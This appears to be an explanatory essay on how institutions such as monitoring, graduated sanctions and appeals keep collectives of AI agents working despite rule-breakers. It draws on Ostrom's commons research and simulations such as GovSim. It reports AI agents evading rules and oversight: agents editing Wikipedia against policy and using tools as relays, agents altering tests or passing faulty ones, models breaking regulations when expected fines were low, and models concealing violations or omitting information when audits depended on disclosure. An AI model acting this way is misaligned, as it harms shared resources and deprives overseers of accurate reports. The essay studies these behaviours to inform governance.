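# Institutions that keep AI agent collectives working despite persistent rule-breaking

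## Shared resources, rule-breakers and what it means to survive

A common-pool resource is hard to fence off, and each user's take leaves less for the others. Fisheries, pastures and groundwater basins are the usual examples. A fisher who lands an extra ton keeps its full value but bears only a fraction of the loss to next year's stock, so a group of fishers can ruin a lake they all want to preserve. Economists long offered two remedies, private ownership and state control. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that had instead run their own fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations, despite some cheating. She traced their success to their institutions, meaning a group's rules and its arrangements for monitoring, enforcing, disputing and changing them.

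AI agents now face the same problem. A language-model agent is a program wrapped around a text-generating model. Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* describes a loop in which the program prompts the model for an action, carries it out, adds the result to a record of what has happened so far, and prompts the model again. When many such agents draw on one resource, trade in one market or work on one platform, they form a collective, even if they have different owners. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two assistants try to book the same holiday room for different users, and one gives way in return for payment. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents haggled over books on an open trading floor on behalf of the company's employees.

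Wikipedia and its sister sites show what happens when some agents ignore the rules. The sites' servers are a common-pool resource, though the articles are not, since one person can read an article without leaving less for the next. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the sites, has long had written policies for automated visitors. Bots may also edit pages if their operators disclose them and volunteer editors approve them. In October 2026, the foundation announced that agents from OpenAI had edited without following those rules, and had tried to use a citation tool and a public note-taking service as relays for fetching data from other websites (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that the foundation counted millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of database queries,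 and that it suspects this traffic contributed to a partial outage of its query service in May. Gizmodo reported on another agent, owned by a private individual who called Wikipedia's ban on it an "overreaction".

### Ostrom's eight principles

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom set out eight features that long-lasting institutions for shared resources tend to have:

1. Boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
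2. Fit: what users may take suits local conditions and matches what they put in.
3. Collective choice: most people who live under the rules have a say in changing them.
4. Monitoring: those who watch the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to them.
5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start small and rise with the number or seriousness of the offences.
6. Conflict resolution: users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
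7. Freedom to organise: outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Nesting: where the resource is part of something larger, small local bodies work inside bigger ones.

Ostrom drew these regularities from human communities, and whether they also hold for software has to be tested. The discussion here focuses on monitoring, graduated sanctions, conflict resolution and collective choice in AI systems, because these bear most directly on members who break rules. The principle of boundaries is relevant when a collective expels a member. Fit, freedom to organise and nesting are covered only briefly.

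### A lake with five fishers

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, and all the catches happen at once. The program then reveals each agent's catch, and the agents talk freely. At the end of the month, the remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. A run lasts twelve months. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

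GovSim agents can talk to each other, but they have no built-in fines and no way to exclude anyone, though later experiments let them write laws. Among the better models, groups that could not talk overused the resource by 22% more than groups that could. Very little of the talk was about enforcement, with only about 1% of remarks making excuses or threatening punishment.

Of the fifteen models tested in GovSim, the best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all twelve months in 53.3% of runs. Many of the others used it up in the first month. Those models are long out of date, but GovSim is still useful for its rules, which are simple enough to work through by hand.

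The largest safe catch is half the stock, because the remaining fish then double and restore it. With a stock of h tons and a total catch of x, the stock fully recovers if 2(h − x) ≥ h, which means x ≤ h/2. Starting from a full lake, the five agents can together catch 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely.

If one agent takes 15 tons while the others keep to 10, the total catch is 55. The first harvest leaves 45 tons, which double to 90. The second leaves 35, which double to 70, and the third leaves 15, which double to 30. The lake then has too little fish for a fourth harvest of 55 tons. An excess of 5 tons does this much damage in three months because the overshoot doubles each month, from 5 tons above the safe level in the first month to 10 in the second and 20 in the third.

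The other four can prevent the collapse by taking less. If they cut to 8.75 tons each from the start, the total is back at 50 and the lake is stable, with the defector still taking 15. (GovSim deals in whole tons, so there three of them would take 9 and one would take 8.)

Suppose each agent needs 7 tons a month to live, a requirement GovSim doesn't have. Four honest agents then need 28 tons, which leaves 22 of the sustainable 50 for a defector. The lake can therefore support one agent that takes more than three times as much as any other. It can't support two defectors that take 15 tons each, because the three honest agents bring the total to 51. That one extra ton also empties the lake, though more slowly. The stock falls from 100 tons to 98, 94, 86, 70 and then 38, which is too little for the sixth harvest.

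Timing matters as much as the size of the cut. If a defector takes 15 tons and the others take only the minimum they need to survive, the total catch is 43 tons, which a stock of 86 can just sustain. If the honest agents cut to that minimum after one bad harvest, when the stock is 90, it recovers to 94 and then to 100. If they wait until after a second bad harvest, the stock is down to 70 and will collapse even if they cut to the minimum.

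These figures show how much fishing the lake can sustain, but the honest agents might not cut their catch, since they would be giving up fish for somebody else's gain. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, illustrate the problem with a parable. A hundred boats hear a warning that there are whales ahead. Ninety turn back, while ten fish on and come home with a full catch. Bariach and Law ask how many will turn back next time. They expect agents from different companies to meet in the same conditions, without fines or reputations to restrain them, and they want the environment to be able to absorb its bad actors. On the lake, that ability is the gap between the 50 tons that can safely be caught each month and the 35 that five agents need. The gap closes quickly if honest agents start to copy the defector.

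### Four kinds of rule-breaker

The published catch shows 15 tons and nothing about why. The remedy depends on the reason, and there are at least four.

Some agents break rules by mistake, which seems to explain much of the overfishing in GovSim. When Piatti and colleagues asked models individually how much to harvest, with no group involved, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. The researchers then added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating the most that every agent could catch without shrinking the stock. Average survival rose by four months, without any punishment. Newer models probably make this mistake less often, but an agent can also go wrong because a rule is ambiguous or its data are out of date, and there too the remedy is better information. A fine helps with such mistakes only to the extent that it gives the agent information.

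An opportunist knows the rule and breaks it when it gains by doing so. Deterrence, which uses the threat of a penalty to change an agent's choices, works on this type of agent. If cheating brings 5 extra tons and the odds of getting caught are one in two, a fine of more than 10 tons gives honesty the higher expected return. GovSim has no fines, but Piatti and colleagues used it to test a related type of agent. They let four GPT-4o agents settle into a pattern for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large catch at first and reduced it after the others had talked to it. Overall, though, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and efficiency, the catch as a share of the best possible, fell from 55% to 31%.

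A persistent defector keeps breaking the rules after being penalised. It may follow a fixed program, its owner may be willing to pay the fines, or the agent's objective may not include fines. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, used the simplest version, bots programmed to overharvest regardless of what the other agents do. Raising the penalty for such an agent achieves nothing unless the penalty also takes away its means of doing harm. That leaves containment, which means limiting the damage by capping the agent's catch, expelling it or living within what it leaves.

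A saboteur wants the collective to fail, so the other agents cannot solve the problem by living within what it leaves. If it finds that the lake can stand losing 22 tons, it will take 23. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, distinguish sabotage from ordinary selfishness. Their simulated market has 18 language-model agents, each told to look after only its own utility, and they add "trolls" instructed to undermine trade. They rewrote the trolls' instructions through six versions to find the most damaging one. With a neutral program available to carry out trades, the worst attack cut the honest agents' utility by 13.3% but did not bring the market down. The defence worked by limiting what a troll could do in a trade, whatever its motives.

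Strictly speaking, a defector breaks a rule for its own gain, so only the opportunist and the persistent defector qualify. An owner can quickly turn one kind of rule-breaker into another by changing its instructions. In practice, a collective learns which kind it has from how the agent responds to information and fines. An agent that stops once it has the facts was probably in error, and one that stops at the first fine was probably an opportunist. A persistent defector is harder to tell from a saboteur because both ignore the fine, and the difference may show only when there is nothing left to gain.

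### Measuring survival

"The collective survived" can mean that it completed its rounds, that its members are still there, that it produced as much as it could have, or that it recovered after a shock. GovSim measures completed rounds as survival time in months, and output as efficiency. It also measures equality as one minus the Gini coefficient, so 1 means equal catches. The figures below apply these measures to a year on the lake, again assuming that an agent that gets less than 7 tons a month drops out.

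| Monthly catch | Harvests met, of 12 | Agents left | Total catch, of 600 tons | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five take 10 | 12 | 5 | 600 | 1.00 |
| One takes 15, four take 10 | 3 | 0 | 195 | 0.94 |
| One takes 15, four take 8.75 | 12 | 5 | 600 | 0.90 |
| One takes 22, four take 7 | 12 | 5 | 600 | 0.76 |
| One takes 25, one drops out, three take 8.33 | 12 | 4 | 600 | 0.75 |

(The collapsing lake's figures assume that the agents split the last 30 tons equally. The last row's equality leaves out the agent that dropped out.)

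The bottom row counts as a success by rounds and by output, even though a member starved. Equality is higher on the lake that collapsed than on any lake that had a defector for the whole year. These numbers are invented, but GovSim also found high equality alongside early collapse. Its agents running on Claude-3 Haiku never got past the first month, yet they scored 91 out of 100 for equality, close to GPT-4o's 94.

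Ng and Shen use a different criterion, under which a mechanism is robust if honest agents' utility stays positive under attack. This rightly excludes the attackers' gains, but it is a weak test, because a market could pass even if attacks cut its value to honest traders by nine-tenths.

None of these totals shows whether a collective was recovering or declining when the count stopped. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues designed a measure for that. They define cooperative resilience as the ability of a group of people, machines or both to anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from and transform in response to events that threaten their joint welfare. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), a later comparison of people with language models, shortens this definition to sustaining collective welfare under disruption.

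To calculate the measure, the researchers run the system once undisturbed, which gives a reference curve for some aspect of welfare, and once with the shock. From the moment of the shock to the lowest point, they divide the area under the disturbed curve by the area under the reference curve. Call the result F, for failure. The same ratio from the lowest point to the end of the recovery period is G. The score for one shock is

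J = (t + F·a + G·b) / (t + a + b)

where t is the time at which the shock arrives, a is how long the decline lasts and b is how long the recovery period lasts. Say a shock comes in month 6, the decline takes two months and the recovery four, with F at 0.8 and G at 0.9. Then J is 11.2/12, or 0.93. The same shock in month 2 scores 0.90. The time before the shock counts as perfect performance, so a late shock flatters the system, and scores are comparable only between runs with the same timetable.

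Two further steps reflect judgements about what resilience is. When there are several shocks, the formula averages the successive scores, then raises the result if they improved or lowers it if they declined. Scores of 0.6 followed by 0.8 give 0.84, and the reverse order gives 0.56. To combine scores for different aspects of welfare, the formula takes the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 combine to 0.45, where an ordinary average would give 0.6.

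Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tried the measure in a simulated orchard, where apples grow back more slowly the fewer are left and a tree picked bare disappears. They tracked apples, trees, equality and hunger. Some groups consisted of agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward), and others of agents running on GPT-4. Which kind of group scored higher depended on the shock. When apples suddenly vanished, the trained agents generally scored higher. When two overharvesting bots joined for a while, the GPT-4 agents scored higher at all three lengths of stay. After the bots left, the GPT-4 agents' harvesting moved back towards its earlier pattern, while the trained agents went on picking as before. However, the bots moved only on alternate steps in the GPT-4 runs, so the two groups did not face the same conditions.

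Longer visits lowered the score for both groups, but every visit ended on schedule, and the orchard then had time to recover. A persistent defector might never leave, and then there may be no recovery period to measure, only the level at which the others keep functioning.

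## What human commons and early software tests show

Some human commons have lasted for centuries despite cheating. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom described the *huertas* of eastern Spain, irrigated farmland around Valencia, Murcia and other towns, where farmers have shared river water under their own rules since the Middle Ages. Water is scarcest when crops need it most, so farmers are most tempted to take extra when theft does the most harm. On many canals the farmers take turns irrigating, and the next in line has good reason to watch the farmer whose turn it is. The farmers also employ guards, and in Valencia a weekly court of irrigators hears complaints.

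Books of fines survive from fifteenth-century Castellón, another of these communities. Ostrom compared about 200 recorded water thefts in a year with some 25,000 opportunities to steal, a rate of 0.8%. The books omit thefts that nobody noticed, so the true rate was probably higher. The fines were generally small, even though stealing water could save a crop in a drought.

In the northern Philippines, irrigation societies called *zanjeras* divert river water with dams of bamboo, leaves and stones. Floods wash the dams out, sometimes several times a year, and members owe days of labour to rebuild them. In 1980, members of the zanjeras that Ostrom discusses turned up for about 94% of their required workdays, and those who stayed away paid most of their fines.

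Rule-breaking persisted in both communities, but it was uncommon. Roughly one act in a hundred broke a rule in one community, and one in seventeen in the other. These cases therefore provide little evidence about a lake where one fisher in five overfishes every month.

Simple deterrence doesn't explain such low rates well, because a farmer about to lose a harvest would often have gained by stealing and paying the fine. Ostrom explains them using "quasi-voluntary compliance", a term the political scientist Margaret Levi had applied to taxpayers. Most taxpayers' compliance is voluntary in that nobody forces them to pay each time, but it is only "quasi-voluntary" because those who don't pay risk punishment. People keep complying as long as they believe that most others do too and that the rules achieve something they want.

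People differ in how much cheating they will tolerate before they cheat too, and small differences can determine how far cheating spreads. Suppose one of ten irrigators always steals water. Of the other nine, one starts stealing once one other person does, another once two others do, another once three do, and so on. The thief prompts the first to steal, the two of them prompt the second, and eventually all ten are stealing. If the first of the nine instead held out until two others stole, nobody would react to the lone thief, and only one in ten would steal.

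If this is right, a small fine can be useful even if it's less than the gain from cheating, because it reassures everyone else that cheats get caught. Monitoring also reassures people, who would otherwise have to guess whether others comply. The worst damage from a persistent defector may come from those who copy it, which was also the worry in Bariach and Law's parable of the fishing boats.

### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

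A huerta has talk, guards, fines and a court, so it's hard to tell which of them keeps it going. Laboratory experiments can test them separately. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner gave groups of eight people tokens to divide each round between a safe investment and a shared resource. The more tokens the group put into the resource, the less each extra token earned. Standard game theory predicts that talking won't change how people divide their tokens, because nobody can enforce a promise.

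Groups that could neither talk nor punish earned about 21% of the maximum the resource could yield. A single conversation raised this to about 55%, and repeated conversations raised it to 73%. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) counted the effect of talk alone among the main findings of this research. GovSim's language-model agents also overused their resource less when they could talk.

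Punishment without talk did much worse. When participants could pay to fine one another but could not speak, the yield rose to 37%, but fees and fines reduced it to 9%, less than with no punishment at all. Groups that talked once and then chose to adopt fines did best. They reached 93%, kept 90% after costs, and broke their agreements only 4% of the time. Groups that had the same choice but rejected fines earned about 56%.

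Only a few groups voted on whether to use fines, and those that chose them may have been more cooperative to begin with. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that penalties alone will help a collective. People who had not agreed on what to do had no shared standard for deciding whom to fine.

### Counting successes and failures

Long-lived cases show that institutions following Ostrom's design principles can last, but testing whether the principles make a difference also requires cases that failed. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) drew 77 cases from 91 studies published after Ostrom's book. For each case, they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and which principles it had followed. They split three of the eight principles in two, making eleven.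 For example, they recorded separately whether there were monitors and whether those monitors were users or answered to users.

Success was more common where a principle was present, for all eleven. The association was statistically significant at the 5% level for every principle except nesting. These are their counts for the features that bear most directly on rule-breakers:

| Feature | Success where present | Success where absent |
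|---|---|---|
| Monitors | 32 of 42 (76%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Conflict resolution | 26 of 34 (76%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Collective choice | 20 of 27 (74%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |

Accountable monitors have the best record by a clear margin. A comparison of two forests in Nepal suggests why. In one, the households that used the forest hired two guards, paid them and checked their work. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and overcutting was becoming a problem by the end of the study.

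Graduated sanctions have a weaker record. Seven communities failed with them, and four succeeded without them. Some of the failures may have had graduated sanctions only on paper. Cox and colleagues describe three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, that all had a formal scale of penalties. Only one applied its scale strictly, and it was also the only one that managed its forest well.

None of this establishes cause and effect, and causation can run the other way. Cox and colleagues discuss a study of 95 community forests in India by Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre, who found that forests with guards were in worse condition. Agrawal and Chhatre concluded that villages hired guards because their forests were already in trouble.

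The data also have large gaps. Only 36 of the 77 cases had usable information on both graduated sanctions and success, and researchers are probably more likely to mention a feature they see at work. All three reviewers were at Indiana University, Ostrom's own university, though they tried to limit bias by following the original researchers' conclusions wherever their own impressions differed.

A community that has good monitors is also likely to have other good arrangements, so counts for single principles can mislead. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases to study combinations of principles. They counted a case as a success only if the resource was in good condition and its users were free of serious conflict and distrust. Under this stricter test, 39 cases succeeded and 30 failed. The successes averaged 8.7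 of the eleven principles, and the failures 4.3.

Among cases with fewer than six principles, 30% of the irrigation systems, 20% of the forests and none of the fisheries succeeded. Baggio and colleagues write that every case with ten or eleven principles succeeded, but their breakdown gives success rates of 86% for irrigation and 83% for forestry among cases with "more than 9". By either account, cases with many principles succeeded far more often than cases with few. They concluded that the presence or absence of a single principle reveals very little.

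Baggio and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis to find the combinations that mattered. This method treats each case as a list of features that are present or absent, and uses Boolean logic to look for the smallest sets of features that go with success. It requires complete information, which only 27 cases had, so they ran it three times: on the complete cases, on all the cases with every gap counted as "absent", and on all the cases with every gap counted as "present". They then checked which results held up.

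Rules that suited local conditions and a fair match between what users put in and what they took out mattered for every type of resource. Other features depended on the resource. Clear rules about who belonged were important for resources that move, such as tuna, while monitoring was more important for those that stay put, such as forests and canals. This makes sense for human users, who can watch a forest more easily than the open sea. The balance between the two may differ on a computing platform, where software can log every request.

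These results are partly circular, because avoiding conflict is part of the definition of success and having ways to resolve conflict is one of the principles. Coding also required judgement, and Baggio and colleagues reported enough disagreements with the earlier coding to call for better guidelines.

### Commons that lasted with few sanctions

The strongest evidence against a central role for graduated sanctions comes from European archives. De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021), in *Taking sanctioning seriously*, studied the written rules of 24 commons, ten in the Netherlands, seven in Spain and seven in England. They chose commons that had lasted at least 180 years and had made or renewed rules in at least three different years. (Their table gives the English commons an average lifespan of 153.6 years, which can't be squared with that cut-off.)

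Only 42% of the rules in the Netherlands and 45% in Spain carried a penalty, compared with 79% in England. The share fell over the life of the Dutch commons, while in England it rose until almost every new rule carried a penalty.

De Moor and colleagues link the difference to self-government. Dutch users met, usually once a year, to set their own rules, and they policed them personally. In Spain, users took part in the village council that regulated the commons. Manorial courts governed English commons, and users served on their juries but had less control. People who had helped make a rule may have understood the reasons for it better and needed less threat of punishment to follow it. This explanation fits quasi-voluntary compliance, but it remains a conjecture because the three countries differed in many other ways.

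Penalties that rose with repeated offences were rare, with a ratio of 0.07 in the Dutch records, 0.01 in the Spanish and 0.00 in the English. In 1621, for example, the Dutch common of Exel fined anyone who kept too many sheep 6 stuivers per animal for a first offence and double that for a second, and left the penalty for a third to be decided. In Coevorden, the common that used rising penalties most, a quarter of these penalties dealt with three immediate dangers to crops and livestock: unbranded horses, badly buried carcasses, and neglected fences and ditches.

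The Spanish commons tended to use another kind of flexibility. Over a quarter of their sanctions varied with the circumstances or the offender, so the same act might carry a heavier penalty at night than by day. De Moor and colleagues count this separately from graduation, but Cox and colleagues used Ostrom's wording, under which a graduated sanction depends on the "seriousness and context of the offense". A heavier fine for theft at night could well qualify. The disagreement is therefore partly about definitions, but the English commons also lasted, with hardly any variation of either kind.

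Some commons also punished people who ignored violations. In 1704, the Dutch common of Raalterwoold set a fine of 2 gold guilders for grazing sheep or cutting turf on protected marshland. A sworn official who failed to report an offender had to pay four times as much. The larger fine addressed second-order free-riding, in which people follow the rules but leave enforcement to others.

The archives have two serious limits as evidence, one of which is survivorship bias. Suppose that 100 commons relied on fines and 60 of them lasted, while 100 did without and only 20 lasted. Fines would have tripled the chance of survival, but a historian who found only the survivors would see that a quarter of them had no fines and might decide that fines were unnecessary. Because De Moor and colleagues included only long-lived commons, they can show that a common could last with few written sanctions, but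 not that sanctions made no difference. Ostrom's long-lived cases have the same weakness, although she also looked at cases that had failed.

The other limit is that the archives record rules, not how they were enforced. A fine may have stayed in the rulebook for a century without anyone collecting it. Neighbours may also have shunned or scolded people for breaking a rule that carried no fine, and left no written record of it. Castellón's books are valuable because they record fines that officials imposed.

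### Six principles in a simulated commons

Software avoids some of these problems because a researcher can run the same collective with and without a feature and count every failure. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis were the first to test Ostrom's principles together in this way, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (2012). They tested the first six principles, using simple programs rather than language models as agents. The seventh, freedom to organise, held automatically because the simulation had no outside authority, and they left the eighth, nesting, for later.

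They first wrote the principles in the Event Calculus, a logic for working out what is true after a series of events. This let them distinguish what an agent can physically do from what the institution gives it the power to do. Any agent can take from the pool, but only a member has the power to make a valid demand for a share, and only if it has not already made one that round and is not under a sanction. They also distinguished power from permission. The gatekeeper, an agent that controls membership, may have the power to expel anyone, but it is permitted to expel a member only when that member's sanctions have reached a set level.

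These rules are linked. Suppose an agent takes more than its allocation and a monitor reports it. The report adds one to the agent's offence count, which gives the head of the institution the power to impose a sanction at the level of that count. The sanctioned agent loses its power to make demands until the head resets the sanction, but the offence stays on its record. The agent can also appeal, and if it wins, both the sanction level and the offence count go down by one.

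For the experiments, Pitt and colleagues rewrote these rules as ordinary program code. A later paper from the same group, *Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations* (Scott, Mertzani and colleagues, 2024), explains that simple versions in logic could not handle large numbers of agents or long histories.

The simulation had 100 members and 20 outsiders, who shared a pool of up to 10,000 units. The pool refilled each round at a rate that changed every 50 rounds. When resources seemed plentiful, members asked for about 50 units each and queued for them. Otherwise they rationed what there was. A run lasted up to 500 rounds and ended early if the pool ran dry or no members were left. Pitt and colleagues ran each setting 100 times.

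In the first set of runs, every member was honest, but half the outsiders stole. With only a guarded boundary, every pool ran dry after about 140 rounds. Adding a formal allocation system more than doubled the lifespan of a fifth of the institutions. When the members also voted each round on whether to queue or ration, every institution lasted to the end.

The members' advantage may have come from deciding more often rather than from choosing collectively. Without voting, an outside authority made the same decision by the same method, but only once every 50 rounds. An outside authority that reconsidered every round might have done just as well.

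In the next, harder set, half the members would take up to 20% more than their allocation, and 5% took the wrong amount by mistake. Pitt and colleagues then added the remaining principles one at a time. The percentages are the total the agents took from the pool over a run, as a share of the theoretical maximum.

| Principles in force | Share of maximum | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries, fit, collective choice | 38% | Four-fifths of pools ran dry before round 140, the rest soon after round 300 |
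| Plus monitoring, with expulsion for a first offence | 50% | Few pools ran dry, but far more than 50 agents were out |
| Plus graduated sanctions | 77% | No pool ran dry, and many more members stayed |
| Plus appeals | 79% | A few pools ran dry early, but membership was higher still |

Under monitoring with instant expulsion, the resource survived because the institution emptied, and many of those expelled had only made a mistake. Graduated sanctions gave members another chance. They were suspended for five rounds after a first offence, ten after a second and fifteen after a third, and expelled after that. Adding appeals spared more of the members who had broken a rule by accident. But some deliberate cheats also won their appeals and became less inclined to reform, which explains the few early collapses.

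Pitt and colleagues also varied the level of monitoring. In these runs no agent took the wrong amount by mistake, and agents were again expelled after their first reported offence. The table again gives the share of the theoretical maximum.

| Members | No monitoring | 1% inspected each round | 10% inspected each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 99% | 91% | 20% |
| Half cheat | 30% | 37% | 65% |

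An honest collective failed under the same amount of monitoring that had rescued a dishonest one. Each inspection used 50 units, so inspecting ten members a round used 500, as much as ten extra members would request. There were no violations to catch, and every pool ran out before round 150. *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, a set of lecture slides by Pitt and Mertzani (2024), summarizes the research as showing that institutions with more principles were more likely to last. The monitoring runs are an exception, because the institution with honest members did best without the added principle of monitoring.

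The gains and penalties from cheating also show why light monitoring did so little to stop it. With 10% of members inspected each round, a cheat goes about ten rounds between reports and gains up to 10 extra units in each, or 100 in all. Under graduated sanctions, it would lose about 250 units in its first suspension, more than it had gained. With 1% inspected, it goes about 100 rounds between reports and gains up to 1,000 units, but the penalty is still 250. The simulated agents didn't make this calculation, but agents that seek their own profit might.

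Pitt and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the six principles are "necessary and sufficient" for an institution to endure. They added the principles in one order and did not test most of the possible combinations. As they acknowledge, the right settings also depended on how the members behaved, and the institution had no way to detect this and adjust.

The simulation is least informative about persistent defectors. Its agents could decide to behave better after a suspension, and much of the benefit of graduated sanctions came from those that did. Under graduated sanctions, an agent that never reforms is expelled after four reports instead of one. With 10% inspected each round, it can cheat for about 40 rounds instead of 10. Expelled agents could still steal from the pool, and expulsion worked only because the program removed them altogether if a monitor caught them.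 A real platform may be able to close an account, but the owner can often open another.

Finally, the monitor in these experiments always saw exactly how much each inspected agent had taken and truthfully reported the amount. Pitt and colleagues note that a fuller system of appeals would have to allow for monitors that make mistakes.

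## Monitoring: detecting violations and filtering false reports

Monitors of real AI agents will make mistakes, and some will have reasons to lie. Whoever designs the monitoring has to choose what to observe, who observes it, how much to spend and how much proof to require.

Rules about quantities that a computer already records are the easiest to monitor. GovSim's program publishes every catch, so anyone can see who has exceeded a quota. Software can also check compliance with some rules by running a test. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave agents programming tasks with five automatic tests each, one of which contradicted the written instructions, so honest code had to fail it. To detect cheating, their software only had to check whether an agent had altered the tests or whether its code passed the faulty one.

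Rules against deceptive advertising or harmful advice require judgement, and on a large platform another language model will probably do most of the judging. It can look at what an agent did, and sometimes at the reasons the agent gave. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as purchasing assistants under an environmental regulation that nearly doubled the price of supplies. In 96% of 6,743 violations, the model mentioned the regulation but still recommended an uncertified supplier, so its answer contained evidence of the violation. In the other 4%, the model mentioned only price, quality or delivery. Two of the four most compliant models had the highest shares of these silent violations, so even if a model seldom breaks the rules, its violations can still be among the hardest to detect.

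### How often to look

An agent that cares only about its own gain will follow a rule if breaking it costs more on average than it brings in. If g is the gain, F the penalty and p the chance of detection, the condition for deterrence is

pF > g

If breaking a rule brings a gain of 5 and the penalty is 20, the chance of detection must be above 25% to deter violations. A penalty of 50 would lower that threshold to 10%, so a collective that must spend resources on every inspection may be tempted to inspect rarely and punish heavily.

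False positives make this trade-off worse. If the monitor wrongly penalises honest agents with probability q, they also face expected losses, and the condition becomes (p − q)F > g. With q at 5% and a penalty of 20, detection must exceed 30%. Raising the penalty to 50 lowers that threshold to 15%, but each honest agent then loses an average of 2.5 units a round, half of what a cheat gains from an offence.

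The chance of detection depends on how often the collective checks and on how good the check is. Suppose a check catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest agents. With a penalty of 20, the collective would have to check about 30% of its members every round. In Pitt and colleagues' simulation, where an inspection used about as many resources as a member usually requested, checking 10% was enough to exhaust an honest collective's resources.

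Okamoto and colleagues tested whether language models weigh the expected fine for breaking a rule against the gain. In the test, breaking a regulation saved the model's fictional company $2,400 on an order of printer toner. When the instructions stated the regulation as a requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. The researchers then added that the fine was $2,400 and an audit was unlikely, which made the expected fine smaller than the saving. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%, while five models stayed at 100%. With a fine of $7,200 and a likely audit, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100%.

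Some models complied less often when a weak penalty was announced than when none was. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found a similar effect at day-care centres, where a fine for collecting children late led to more late collections, apparently because parents treated it as a price. News of actual enforcement increased compliance. Under a milder wording of the regulation and the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but 92% when the instructions added that another company had been fined. Each of these figures rests on at most 25 trials, so small differences may be due to chance, but the differences here are large.

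The models in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also followed incentives closely when each choice was listed with its expected payoff. When they had only a description of the audit policy, far fewer worked out that honesty had the higher expected payoff. Models overwhelmingly left things out when the chance of an audit depended on what they reported, and overwhelmingly told the truth when it did not. A designer could easily make the mistake of focusing inspections on the agents that disclose the most, which will teach the others to disclose less.

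Merely telling agents that someone is watching seems to do little to prevent violations. Ozer and colleagues forbade their agents to discuss their tasks in the team chat, and told half the teams that a human auditor would read it. In those teams, 6.3% of agents broke the rule, compared with 3.2% in the others. Most of their messages pointed out the faulty test, and some addressed "the team lead", so a few agents may have seen the monitored chat as a way to reach a human. In *CheatBench* (2026), a comparison of nine agents, those that said they suspected their honesty was being tested cheated no less than the rest.

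Monitoring is useful even against persistent defectors, because a collective has to identify them before it can contain them. But when the penalty is expulsion, a mistake removes an honest agent from the collective.

### When most agents are honest

Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents cheat, and a check again catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest agents. It flags 90 cheats and 45 honest agents, so a third of those flagged are innocent. If only 10 of the 1,000 cheat, the same check flags 9 cheats and about 50 honest agents, so about 85% of those flagged are innocent. The share rises because there are fewer cheats to catch and more honest agents to flag by mistake. In a collective where cheating is as rare as the 0.8% theft rate recorded among Castellón's irrigators, a single flag would be very weak evidence of cheating.

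Repeated checks increase the share of honest agents who are wrongly flagged. If the collective checks everyone once a month and each month's errors are independent, 46% of honest agents will get at least one flag within a year. Expelling agents at their first flag would then remove nearly half the honest members.

One remedy is to require a second check before acting. In the example with 100 cheats, two independent checks would both flag 81 cheats and only about 2 honest agents, but 19 cheats would escape instead of 10. These figures hold only if the checks make independent errors, and two copies of one model looking at the same evidence will often make the same mistake. Even with independent checks, honest agents who are wrongly flagged need some way to contest the finding.

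Another remedy is to check where cheating is more likely. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that when a trading agent had received a deceptive or otherwise misaligned email, its odds of sending one were 1.65 times as high. If cheating in general followed that pattern, checking only agents that had just dealt with a cheat would reduce the innocent share of those flagged from 33% to 23%. The gain is useful but modest, and the method puts extra suspicion on recent victims of cheating.

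### Watching as a by-product

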